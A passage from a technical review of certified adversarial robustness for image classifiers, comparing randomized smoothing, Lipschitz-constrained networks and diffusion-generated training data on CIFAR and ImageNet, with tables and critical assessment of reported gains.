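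Salman and colleagues used the same 500,000 photographs with a stronger training method. For each training image, they searched for a small change that lowers the smoothed classifier's probability for the correct class, averaging over several noisy copies to estimate the direction of the change. They then trained the base network on noisy copies of the changed image. Without extra data, their method raised the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's 43% to 58%. Adding the photographs raised it to 63%.

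The photographs helped less at larger radii. Certified accuracy rose from 73% to 80% at a radius of 0.25 and from 38% to 40% at 1.0, and stayed at 29% at 1.5. Pre-training on ImageNet gave similar gains, and combining it with the photographs added almost nothing. These figures come from the best model at each radius among many hyperparameter settings, so differences of one or two points mean little. The photographs may help less at large radii because those radii require heavier noise, which hides much of what a model could learn from an extra image.

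The best model of Salman and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 68.2% at a radius of 0.435. It probably used extra data, because their best results without any were 73% at 0.25 and 58% at 0.5. Zhang and Sun estimated that no classifier could exceed 67.49% at l-infinity 2/255. The 68.2% result doesn't refute that estimate, because it is only 0.7 points higher and the sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point, but it does show that smoothing had already reached the supposed limit in 2019.

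### Ten million generated images

In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced the extra photographs with 10 million images from a DDPM trained on CIFAR-10, or 200 for every real training image. They labeled the generated images with LaNet, a classifier with 99.0% test accuracy. Generating one million images took almost 24 hours on a machine with four GPUs, so 10 million would take about ten days.

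They kept the stability loss, with β = 6 and σ = 0.25, and computed it separately on real and generated images:

total loss = 0.4 · (average loss on real images) + 0.6 · (average loss on generated images).

The weights came from trial runs with a range of values. Each batch held equal numbers of real and generated images, so training took twice as long as it did without generated images, no matter how many there were. If an epoch is one pass over the real images, 200 epochs of training would use each generated image about once. The experiment of Carmon and colleagues used each extra photograph about 40 times.

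Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet-28-10. The table sets their results beside the earlier ones with photographs.

| Source | Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | Wide ResNet-28-10 | none | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| Carmon and colleagues | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* | ResNet-18 | 10 million generated | 79.4% | 64.6% |
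| *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 10 million generated | 80.4% | 66.2% |

The first row is the baseline for the last row, with the same network, loss, noise level and number of noisy copies, so the gain from the data alone is 7.6 points. But Sehwag and colleagues list exactly the figures that Carmon and colleagues had published, so they appear to have copied the baseline rather than retrained it. The two runs differ in batch size and number of epochs, and possibly in details of the code. Sehwag and colleagues also report a slightly smaller radius, 110/255 (0.431) instead of the baseline's 0.435, which favors the generated images, though probably by only a few tenths of a point.

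None of these differences seems large enough to account for 7.6 points. The baseline did not improve with longer training, and its three runs agreed to within about a point. The ResNet-18 result also supports this, since with generated images this smaller network exceeded the larger network's baseline by 6.0 points. Sehwag and colleagues also plot certified accuracy against radius for both networks, and the runs with generated images are above the baseline at every radius. Their table gives one figure per network and no spread between runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

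The comparison with real photographs is less informative. The generated images led 66.2% to 63.8%, but there were twenty times as many of them and a more accurate classifier had labeled them. Carmon and colleagues also note that many of the photographs labeled as frogs or deer showed neither animal. A fair test would use equal numbers of images and the same labeling classifier. The result still shows that images from a model trained only on CIFAR-10 can be at least as useful as a large set of roughly selected new photographs.

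Sehwag and colleagues chose the DDPM after comparing seven generators. They measured a classifier's robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest misclassified point. They proved that this average differs between real and generated images by at most the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, taken class by class.

The Wasserstein distance is hard to compute, so they trained networks to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs both. If two sets of images lie close together, a small perturbation makes them indistinguishable. The DDPM images became almost indistinguishable from real ones at very small perturbations. Images from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, remained distinguishable at larger perturbations, although StyleGAN had the better FID (2.92 against 3.17).

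The ranking matched how useful the images were. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained only on a million DDPM images had 53.1% accuracy under attack on real test images, compared with 45.0% when trained on StyleGAN images and 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real training images. These tests used adversarial training, so they are only indirect evidence of which generator is best for smoothing. They also predate EDM, and we can't tell from the certified results with DDPM images how much a better generator would add.

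### Diffusion models as denoisers

Later smoothing research used diffusion models at test time, in a base classifier made of a diffusion denoiser followed by an ordinary network. The denoiser removes most of the noise from each copy, which makes the image much easier for the network to classify. Carlini and colleagues (2022) used this method in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *DiffSmooth*.

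A DDPM is trained on images of the form

√a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and a falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise level rises. The noisy copies used for smoothing have the form x + σε. Multiplying such a copy by √a gives it the form the diffusion model expects, provided that σ² = (1 − a)/a. One therefore looks up the noise level with this value of a, scales the copy, and has the model predict ε. Subtracting the predicted noise and undoing the scaling gives an estimate of the clean image in a single step. The usual many-step procedure adds a little new noise at each step, which would gradually erase information about the original image.

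According to Zhang and colleagues, this method gave the best certified accuracy at small radii, but its accuracy fell quickly from a radius of about 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on ImageNet. A later method, DensePure, denoises each copy in many steps, repeats this with different random noise, and takes a majority vote. It is more accurate but much slower. DiffSmooth denoises each copy once, then makes several versions of the result by adding smaller amounts of noise. A network trained on noisy images classifies these versions, and its average confidence decides the copy's vote. Placing a diffusion model in front of such a network without this second round of noise did not help much.

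Zhang and colleagues report that DiffSmooth raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 from 39.4% to 43.6%. Some of their other headline figures are hard to interpret. They give 42.8% as the previous best at a radius of 0.5, although Salman and colleagues had reached 58% at that radius without extra data. On ImageNet they report 53.0% at a radius of 1.5 but 48.2% at 1.0. Any image certified at 1.5 is also certified at 1.0, so 48.2% cannot be the best result at the smaller radius.

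The success of denoisers shows that a diffusion model holds information that a smoothed classifier can use, but not how much of it a network can learn from the model's images. In the method of Carlini and colleagues, the network behind the denoiser can be a standard one trained without generated images, and in that case the method's certified accuracy includes no gain from generated training data. One could also train this network on generated images. Measuring the benefit of doing so would require comparing it with a network trained without them, using the same denoiser for both.

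Denoising also takes up most of the certification time. Zhang and colleagues measured 553 seconds to denoise the 10,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet image and 11 seconds to classify them.

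## How are generated images used to train a Lipschitz-constrained network?

Generated images serve as extra labeled examples for training a Lipschitz-constrained network, which aims to keep the network's Lipschitz constant small while widening the margins. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) added them to the training of a network called LiResNet. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, by several of the same researchers, then improved both the network and the supply of images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.0% to 78.1% at an l2 radius of 36/255, and a little under a third of the rise came from better use of generated images.

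### From the training set to a batch

The first step is to train a diffusion model on the classifier's own training set, an idea both papers take from adversarial training. For LiResNet, Hu and colleagues used IDDPM, an improved version of DDPM with an FID of 3.27 on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate class-conditional model on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. They generated a million images per dataset and describe no filtering. For the later network, Hu and colleagues switched to EDM and discarded the 20% of images whose labels looked most doubtful.

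Each LiResNet training batch mixed 256 real images with 256 generated ones. There were twenty generated images for every real one, so drawing at random from the combined set would have made about 95% of each batch generated. With the fixed mixture, each real image appeared twenty times as often as each generated one. LiResNet trained for 800 epochs. If an epoch is one pass over the real images, the network processed each real CIFAR-10 image 800 times and each generated image about 40 times.

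Because the generated images repeat much less often, they need less artificial variation. Hu and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped both real and generated images, but applied RandAugment, which adds randomly chosen distortions, only to the real ones. They otherwise treated both kinds the same way in training.

### The GloRo certificate

Both networks use GloRo, a method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). It adds one artificial class, written ⊥, which stands for "not certified". Let f_i(x) be the score of class i and j the class with the highest score. The score of the extra class is

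f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of [ f_i(x) + ε · K_ji ].

K_ji bounds how fast the difference between the scores of classes j and i can change as the input changes. If f_j(x) is at least f_⊥(x), no other class can score higher than j within radius ε of x, so the network returns j. Otherwise it returns ⊥.

To compute K_ji, one uses the fact that the last layer is linear. Each class score is the inner product of a weight vector w_i with the features from the layer before, plus a constant. The gap between j and i therefore depends on the features only through w_j − w_i. If K is the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer, then

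K_ji = ‖w_j − w_i‖ · K.

This is at most √2 times the Lipschitz bound for the whole network, the factor that Tsuzuku and colleagues use in their simpler certificate. It can be much smaller when two classes have similar weight vectors.

Suppose an image has scores of 2.00 for cat, 1.80 for dog and 1.75 for truck, and K is 1 for the cat-dog pair and 2 for the cat-truck pair. At ε = 0.141, the dog score can gain at most 0.14 on the cat score, less than its deficit of 0.20. The truck score can gain up to 0.28, more than its deficit of 0.25, so the certificate fails because of truck even though dog is the runner-up. The certified radius is 0.125, which is the truck's deficit divided by its K of 2.

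GloRo doesn't fix the Lipschitz constant of any layer. The original version applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to all the scores, including f_⊥, which contains the Lipschitz bound, so lowering the loss also lowers the bound. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, the bounds were several orders of magnitude smaller than for ordinary networks, but they were still loose. The steepest slopes found near individual images were 6% to 35% of the bound, so the bound could be up to about 17 times larger than necessary.

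### The EMMA loss

The extra class accounts for only the competing class closest to overtaking the top one. With many classes, this competitor keeps changing. Hu and colleagues measured how often a training image's second-highest class changed from one epoch to the next. During the first 100 epochs, it changed for more than 30% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, compared with about 10% in CIFAR-10. Lowering one competing class's score can let another's rise, so progress made in one epoch may be lost in the next.

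Their alternative, Efficient Margin Maximization or EMMA, handles all rivals together. For an image with label y, the radius currently certified against class i is

κ_i = (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / K_yi.

EMMA limits this value to the range from 0 to ε, calls the result ε̃_i, and computes

loss = −log [ exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x) + ε̃_i · K_yi) ],

where the sum includes the labeled class itself with ε̃_y = 0. This is cross-entropy with a handicap. Each rival gets extra points, and the labeled class has to win anyway.

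The size of the handicap depends on how the image is doing:

- If class i already beats the labeled class, κ_i is negative and ε̃_i is 0. The loss for this pair is then ordinary cross-entropy, which only tries to get the classification right.
- If the labeled class leads but the certificate falls short of ε, the handicap is exactly large enough to produce a tie. In the example above, the truck class gets 0.25 points and rises to 2.00, level with cat.
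- If the certificate reaches ε, the handicap stops growing. The dog class gets 0.14 points and stays at 1.94. As the lead grows further, the loss falls and the network's capacity becomes available for other images.

In the middle case, the training algorithm must treat ε̃_i as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise f_i + ε̃_i · K_yi would equal f_y, the rival score would cancel out, and the image would not train the network to lower that score. With ε̃_i held constant, the gradient step raises the labeled score and lowers both the rival score and the Lipschitz bound.

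The first case also limits the damage from a mislabeled generated image, because EMMA requires a margin around the wrong label only if the network starts to predict that label.

Hu and colleagues compared EMMA with a loss that always adds the full ε · K_yi. That loss constrained the network more, so they had to weaken the augmentation or lower the training radius to avoid underfitting, and the results were worse overall. EMMA also improved LiResNet's certified accuracy over TRADES, an earlier GloRo loss that balances accuracy against robustness. The gain was only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, but 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 and more than a point on Tiny-ImageNet, which fits the argument about the number of classes.

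LiResNet is tested at a radius of 36/255, but its training radius starts at a tenth of that, rises steadily until halfway through training, and then stays at 72/255, twice the test radius. The later network's training radius goes up to 108/255 because Hu and colleagues also wanted to certify it at that radius.

### The LiResNet architecture

Multiplying the layers' bounds makes the overall bound especially loose in residual networks. A residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a small network, and the usual bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g. This bound is exact only if x and g(x) point in the same direction where g stretches its input the most. If g rotates its input by 90 degrees, for example, the block stretches it by a factor of √2, but the bound is 2. Over twelve such blocks, the actual factor is 64 and the bound is 4,096.

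LiResNet uses a single convolution for g, so x + Conv(x) is itself a convolution with slightly different weights, and one can estimate its Lipschitz constant directly. Between the blocks, an activation called MinMax adds nonlinearity by sorting features in pairs. The largest CIFAR version has 12 blocks, each with 512 channels, and 49 million parameters in total.

The change lets deeper networks reach higher certified accuracy. Going from 6 to 18 blocks at a width of 256 channels raised LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.5% to 66.6%. Conventional residual networks stayed at about 60%. Plain convolutional networks fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12 and failed to train with 18.

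Adding the million generated images to the largest LiResNet's training data raised certified accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10, from 38.3% to 41.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 30.6% to 33.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose by 0.8, 0.3 and 2.1 points. These figures are averages over five runs, which is unusual in this field, but Hu and colleagues don't report the spread. Batches were twice as large with generated images, so the network processed twice as many images. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of new images from that of longer training.

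### Certifying the finished network

After training, each real test image passes through the network once, and it counts toward certified accuracy if its true class has the highest score and that score is at least f_⊥. The certifier uses the GloRo formula with the test radius, not the EMMA handicap. A single pass takes so little computation that Hu and colleagues could certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute.

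The certificate's reliability depends on how accurately the Lipschitz constant is estimated. For a convolution, LiResNet uses the power method, which repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose to a vector until the vector lines up with the direction the layer stretches most. Brau and colleagues point out that this estimate approaches the true value from below. Stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Gram iteration avoids this problem because it approaches the constant from above.

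### Eight orthogonal layers

Hu and colleagues report that LiResNet stopped improving at around a dozen blocks and 512 channels, when it still couldn't fit the CIFAR-10 training set completely. They placed eight dense layers of 2,048 units each after the convolutions instead of adding more blocks. Every output of a dense layer depends on every input, so these layers add about 34 million weights for fairly little computation.

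The dense layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and leaves the product of bounds unchanged. To build such a matrix, the method adds the identity matrix to an unconstrained matrix V, then makes the rows of the result perpendicular and of unit length. It does the second step with a Cholesky decomposition, which gives the same matrix as the textbook Gram–Schmidt procedure but is faster and numerically more stable. Adding the identity works like a residual connection and makes a stack of these layers easier to train. They are called Cholesky-orthogonalized residual dense (CHORD) layers, and the network is called CHORD LiResNet.

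Hu and colleagues made the changes one after another and recorded certified accuracy at 36/255:

| Network and data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with a million IDDPM images | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| With eight dense layers | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| With orthogonal layers in the part before them | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| With CHORD layers in place of the eight dense layers | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| With the better data pipeline | 78.1% | 50.1% |

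The changes to the network added 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on CIFAR-100, while the better pipeline added 2.5 and 3.6. The first row already includes generated images, so the 2.5 points measure the gain from replacing a simple pipeline with a better one, not from adding generated images to real ones.

The finished network has a clean accuracy of 87.0% on CIFAR-10, and its certified accuracy is 78.1% at 36/255, 66.6% at 72/255 and 53.5% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues also tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and its accuracy under attack was 82.3% at 36/255 and 69.6% at 108/255. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 78.1% and 82.3% at 36/255, but could be anywhere from 53.5% to 69.6% at 108/255.

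### Generator, filter and ratio

A second set of experiments divides the pipeline into its parts, with CHORD LiResNet as the network throughout. These are the certified accuracies at 36/255:

| Generator | Filter | Real to generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1:0 | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| IDDPM | no | 1:1 | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| IDDPM | yes | 1:1 | 75.9% | 47.6% |
| EDM | no | 1:1 | 76.1% | 47.3% |
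| EDM | yes | 1:1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| EDM | yes | 1:2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| EDM | yes | 1:3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| EDM | yes | 0:1 | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from raising the ratio of generated to real images. Switching from IDDPM to EDM without the filter added 0.5 points, applying the filter added another 0.4, and raising the ratio from 1:1 to 3:1 added 1.6. On CIFAR-100, the same steps added 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 points. EDM has a much better FID than IDDPM, but switching to it helped less than raising the ratio.

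When trained on real images only (first row), this network has a certified accuracy 8.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 points lower on CIFAR-100 than with the best mixture. It also scores slightly below the older LiResNet trained with generated images, so the eight extra layers are of limited use without generated images. The simplest pipeline, which adds unfiltered IDDPM images at a one-to-one ratio, raised the new network's CIFAR-10 result by 6.4 points, twice the 3.2 points that similar data gave LiResNet.

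These differences are large enough to be convincing, but the smaller ones in the table are not. Hu and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no measure of spread. Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed or a small change in the training schedule can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. On CIFAR-10, the effects of the generator and the filter are at or below that level. But each effect has the same sign in all four comparisons, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

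### The filter and its outside data

Hu and colleagues scored the generated images with a ResNeXt-101, a large image classifier that other researchers had pre-trained on 940 million images. They retrained only its last layer on each dataset, and it reached a test accuracy of 94% on CIFAR-10, 86% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on Tiny-ImageNet.

The pipeline therefore uses outside data, even though the diffusion model does not. The certified network is not trained on any of the 940 million images, but the classifier was, and it selects which generated images the network is trained on. If an image intended as a leopard looks more like a tiger, the classifier may recognize this because its pre-training data included many animals. A network trained only on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images of each animal, might miss the error.

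In the ablation, with equal numbers of real and generated images, the filter added 0.3 points with IDDPM and 0.4 with EDM on CIFAR-10, and 1.1 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-100. If it adds as much with three generated images per real one, the best network would reach about 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 48.9% on CIFAR-100 without it. The filter could add somewhat more at that ratio, because generated images make up three quarters of each batch instead of half, so wrong labels are more frequent. It would still account for a small part of the 8.9 and 11.1 points that the generated images add in total.

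Hu and colleagues attribute the larger effect on CIFAR-100 to its greater number of classes, which makes the diffusion model produce more images that don't match their labels. The outside data was probably unnecessary on CIFAR-10, since Carmon and colleagues' labeling classifier didn't use it and was more accurate than the ResNeXt. It is less clear that a classifier without outside data would have done as well on CIFAR-100.

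The question also affects *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales Lipschitz-constrained networks to billions of parameters and uses generated images that Hu's group provided. If these are the filtered images, the certified accuracies *LipNeXt* reports with generated data depend on the same 940 million images.

### How much of each batch should be generated?

With CHORD LiResNet, certified accuracy rose with every increase in the generated share up to 75%, then fell by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100 when the network trained only on generated images. Hu and colleagues did not test shares between 75% and 100%, so the best share may be higher than the one they chose. They suggest that mixing helps because generated images are easier to classify on average, and they attribute the decline without real images to overfitting.

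Batch size and the total amount of training may have changed along with the ratio in these runs. The final recipe uses 256 real and 768 generated images per batch, or 1,024 in total. If the other ratios also kept 256 real images, a higher share of generated images meant larger batches and more training overall. Part of the 1.6-point difference between the one-to-one and one-to-three ratios would then be due to the additional computation.

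Altstidl and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the number of images per epoch at 50,000, so each generated image replaced a real one. At a generated share of 70%, an epoch had 35,000 generated and 15,000 real images. Their first network was a small version of LOT, a convolutional network with orthogonal layers and an l2 certificate. Their second was an l∞-dist net, which has an l-infinity certificate and whose units compute distances instead of weighted sums. Clean accuracy leveled off at a generated share of about 60% and certified accuracy at about 70%. Both networks were more accurate when trained only on generated images than only on real ones, as CHORD LiResNet was. Since the amount of training was the same, this advantage must come from the images themselves, although each result is from a single run.

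Both studies support using roughly 70% to 75% generated images, but their results differ above that share. Altstidl and colleagues found no marked decline when they removed the real images, and they suggest that generated images alone may eventually be enough to train such networks. Differences in the networks could explain the conflicting results. The other study's filter could also explain them if it left too few hard images for training without real ones, since Altstidl and colleagues used unfiltered images. Neither study tested this explanation by training the same network on generated images alone, with and without the filter.

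The best share of generated images is similar in adversarial training. With a million EDM images, Wang and colleagues found that both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack were highest when 70% of each batch was generated. They raised the share to 80% when they used more than a million images. In adversarial training, accuracy falls clearly once the share goes well past the optimum. This also happened with CHORD LiResNet, but not with the two networks of Altstidl and colleagues.

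## How much does certified accuracy rise when only the training data changes?

To isolate the effect of generated images, Altstidl and colleagues trained each network with the same method on CIFAR-10 alone and on a mixture of real and EDM-generated images, always with 50,000 images per epoch. Across four Lipschitz-constrained networks, certified accuracy rose by 2.9 to 5.3 points with the longest training. For three of the four, the gain shrinks or disappears against the best previously reported result for a similar network trained on real images.

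For each norm, the experiments used the two highest-ranked networks on a public leaderboard. A side experiment tried interval-bound training, but generated images didn't help there. The unfiltered generated images came in pools of seven sizes, from 50,000 to 10 million. Every epoch had the same length, so a larger pool reduced repetition without adding training. At a generated share of 70%, a network processes 21 million generated images over 600 epochs, which is 21 passes through a pool of one million but only about two through a pool of 10 million. It processes each real image about 180 times, compared with 600 when it trains on real images alone.

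### The four networks

Two of the networks have l-infinity certificates. In an l-infinity-distance net, each unit stores a vector w and compares it with its input x. The output is the largest absolute difference between their entries, plus a constant b:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

If no entry of x changes by more than ε, none of the differences changes by more than ε, and neither does the largest difference. Every layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the l-infinity norm, and so does the whole network.

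Such units are hard to train because the output depends on only one entry of the input, so the gradient is zero for all the others. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace the largest difference with the p-norm of all the differences during training. Training starts at p = 8 and raises p to 1,000, where the p-norm almost equals the largest difference.

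*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents SortNet, which also uses the smaller differences. Each unit sorts the differences from largest to smallest and adds them up with weights 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. With ρ = 0.15, the first three weights are 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02. The weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1.

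Sorting is slow, so training instead drops each difference at random with probability ρ and takes the largest one left. The largest difference is kept with probability 1 − ρ, the second largest becomes the maximum with probability ρ(1 − ρ), and so on, so the average output equals the weighted sum. This is a form of dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting by disabling random parts of a network during training. At ρ = 0 nothing is dropped, and a SortNet unit becomes an l-infinity-distance unit.

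The other two networks, LOT and GloroNet, have l2 certificates. Xu, Li and Li introduced LOT, an orthogonal network, in *LOT* (2022), and Altstidl and colleagues trained versions with 10, 20 and 40 layers. Altstidl and colleagues use the name GloroNet for LiResNet, the residual network of Hu and colleagues. The largest GloroNet they trained has 18 blocks of 256 channels and is smaller than the LiResNet that reached 70.1% with generated images.

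### Gains on CIFAR-10

The table gives the results for the longest training runs, with the largest versions of LOT and GloroNet. The radius is 8/255 for the two l-infinity networks and 36/255 for the two l2 networks.

| Network | Epochs | Clean, real only | Clean, with generated | Certified, real only | Certified, with generated | Data-only gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity-distance net | 1,600 | 57.19% | 62.02% | 34.00% | 37.53% | 3.53 |
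| SortNet without dropout | 6,000 | 54.81% | 54.75% | 36.50% | 41.78% | 5.28 |
| LOT, 40 layers | 600 | 76.62% | 81.42% | 64.39% | 69.05% | 4.66 |
| GloroNet, 18 blocks | 2,400 | 79.33% | 80.28% | 65.21% | 68.12% | 2.91 |

Clean accuracy rose by almost 5 points for the l-infinity-distance net and LOT and by 1 point for GloroNet. It stayed the same for SortNet, so its gain in certified accuracy comes from certifying more of the images it classifies correctly.

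Each figure comes from a single training run, so it is subject to the variation of 0.5 to 1 point that Altstidl and colleagues warn about. A run takes one to two days on an A100 graphics card, and training every configuration once took about 5,000 GPU hours. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their SortNet networks eight times. On real CIFAR-10 images at l-infinity 8/255, certified accuracy ranged from 39.29% to 40.39%, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. If the other networks vary by a similar amount, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about half a point, and all four gains are several times larger than that.

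The table also shows only the best of the three largest pools, which hold 1, 5 and 10 million images. Averaged over those pools, the gains are 3.25, 5.19, 4.61 and 2.88 points, so picking the best adds less than 0.3 points to any of them. Since pool size made little difference beyond a million images, the three runs are also roughly repetitions of one another. LOT, for example, reached 68.93%, 69.05% and 69.03%. Altstidl and colleagues tried 27 combinations of network, size, dropout setting and training length on each of these pools, making 81 runs with generated images. All 81 had a higher certified accuracy than the matching run on real images, although the smallest gain was only 0.63 points.

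The reported results also appear to come from the best epoch of each run instead of the last. This is unlikely to inflate the gains, because the best and last epochs differed by less than half a point. The largest differences were in runs without generated images, so using the best epoch helps the baselines at least as much.

The choice of test images is also a minor source of uncertainty. Altstidl and colleagues compared the best 40-layer LOT networks trained with and without generated images. The network trained with them correctly classified and certified 698 test images that the other network did not, but failed on 246 that the other network did certify correctly. The net gain of 452 images has a sampling error of about 30.

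### Longer training and larger networks

Longer training helped mainly when the training set included generated images. Increasing training from 200 to 600 epochs raised the certified accuracy of the 40-layer LOT from 67.58% to 69.05% with generated images, but lowered it from 64.53% to 64.39% without them. For the largest GloroNet, going from 800 to 2,400 epochs added 1.06 points with generated images and 0.12 without.

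Hu and colleagues' LiResNet gained 3.2 points when trained with generated images, but it also processed twice as many images in that training. The GloroNet results suggest that longer training on real images alone would have produced little of that gain. Longer training may still have increased the benefit of the generated images, since GloroNet's gain from them grew from 1.97 to 2.91 points as training lengthened.

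For SortNet without dropout, the gain from generated images grew from 4.27 points after 3,000 epochs to 5.28 after 6,000, mostly because the baseline fell from 37.44% to 36.50%. The network trained with generated images improved by only 0.07 points over the same period.

Network size affected certified accuracy less than the training data did. The smallest version of each network trained with generated images outperformed the largest version trained without them. With generated images and the longest training, certified accuracy was 68.07%, 68.66% and 69.05% for LOT with 10, 20 and 40 layers, and it rose from 66.60% for the smallest GloroNet to 68.12% for the largest. When the networks were trained only on real images, the same increases in size added 0.6 points for LOT and 1.1 for GloroNet. Larger networks thus seem to benefit slightly more from generated images, but the difference is about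 half a point, which is within the variation between runs.

### How the baseline sets the size of the gain

SortNet has the largest gain in the table, but this depends heavily on the decision to remove dropout. These are its certified accuracies under all four training setups:

| Dropout | Epochs | Real only | With generated | Data-only gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 3,000 | 39.72% | 41.32% | 1.60 |
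| yes | 6,000 | 39.05% | 40.70% | 1.65 |
| no | 3,000 | 37.44% | 41.71% | 4.27 |
| no | 6,000 | 36.50% | 41.78% | 5.28 |

When trained with generated images, the four setups have certified accuracies within about a point of each other. When trained on real images, they span more than 3 points because the network overfits without dropout. Most of the variation in the gain therefore comes from the real-image baseline.

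With generated training data, certified accuracy reaches 41.78%, which is 5.28 points above the same configuration trained on real images. It is 2.06 points above the best configuration trained on real images, which uses dropout, and 1.39 points above the earlier published record of 40.39%. That record was the best of eight runs by Zhang and colleagues. Their median was 40.08%, so the lead over a typical run is 1.70 points.

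Someone who had only real images would keep dropout, so 2.06 points is the better estimate of what generated images add in practice. Even that comparison slightly favors the generated images, because the 41.78% with them is the best of twelve runs and the 39.72% without them is the best of four. The difference is still about four times the typical variation between two runs.

The l-infinity-distance net compares less favorably with published results. Altstidl and colleagues' baseline for it was 34.00%, and their network trained with generated images reached 37.53%. That is still 2.5 points below the 40.06% that Zhang and colleagues reached in 2021, also as a median of eight runs, with a network of the same depth and width trained on real images.

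The 2021 improvement came from a new loss function. The earlier procedure used a hinge loss, which penalizes any image whose margin is below a target. But at p = 8 the network's Lipschitz bound is about 568 rather than 1, so a large margin early in training is weak evidence of robustness. By the end of training, only 1.62% of the training images had the target margin. The new loss relies on cross-entropy while p is small, then shifts to a hinge loss that ignores misclassified images. Certified accuracy rose from 33.30% to 40.06%, a larger increase than any data-only gain on CIFAR-10 in the study by Altstidl and colleagues.

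Their baseline resembles the result of the earlier procedure, which reached 56.80% clean and 33.30% certified accuracy, so they may have trained the network in a similar way, although they cite the 2021 paper. If so, the generated images partly made up for a weakness in training that a better loss could fix without new data. The comparison with SortNet also suggests that training matters a great deal. Without dropout, SortNet computes the same kind of function as the l-infinity-distance net and has the same number of layers and units, so the 4-point difference between the two networks trained with generated images must come from how they were trained.

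A similar reservation applies to GloroNet. Hu and colleagues reported 66.6% for a LiResNet of the same size trained on real images, while the baseline here is 65.21%. Generated images add 1.5 points to their figure, instead of 2.91 to the baseline here.

The gain is best supported for LOT. The original paper, *LOT*, reports certified accuracies of 63.12%, 64.30% and 63.50% for 10, 20 and 40 layers, close to Altstidl and colleagues' baselines. Their best LOT network exceeds their best LOT baseline by 4.52 points. Generated images also raised the 40-layer network from 64.35% to 68.70%, or 4.35 points, under the original learning-rate schedule, so the gain doesn't depend on their choice of schedule.

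Generated images also changed the ranking of the two l2 networks. GloroNet led LOT by 0.8 points on real images and trailed it by 0.9 with generated ones, so comparing two architectures on real images alone may not predict which is better with more data. Altstidl and colleagues recommend testing new methods with generated images and listing those results separately from results on real images.

### The claimed l2 record

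In the first version of *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) presented LOT's 69.05% as a new record. Their reported improvement of 3.95 points implies a previous best of 65.10%, which came from the leaderboard. They also wrote that nobody had yet combined generated data with deterministic certified training.

The 2024 version acknowledges that Hu and colleagues had already done so. Its conclusion cites their 70.1%, about a point higher than LOT's result, but the abstract still claims the record. Hu and colleagues' network also reached 66.9% certified accuracy on real images, above the leaderboard entry. The 3.95 points are therefore the gap to one leaderboard entry and don't measure the effect of generated images. The relevant figure is LOT's gain of 4.66 points from changing only the training data, which doesn't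 depend on who held the record.

### CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, Altstidl and colleagues trained the same four networks without extending the training length. The gains vary much more:

| Network | Clean, real only | Clean, with generated | Certified, real only | Certified, with generated | Data-only gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity-distance net | 25.99% | 27.73% | 9.36% | 10.47% | 1.11 |
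| SortNet without dropout | 24.93% | 27.58% | 9.20% | 17.28% | 8.08 |
| LOT, 40 layers | 46.60% | 50.68% | 32.92% | 36.56% | 3.64 |
| GloroNet, 18 blocks | 51.57% | 51.71% | 36.41% | 38.90% | 2.49 |

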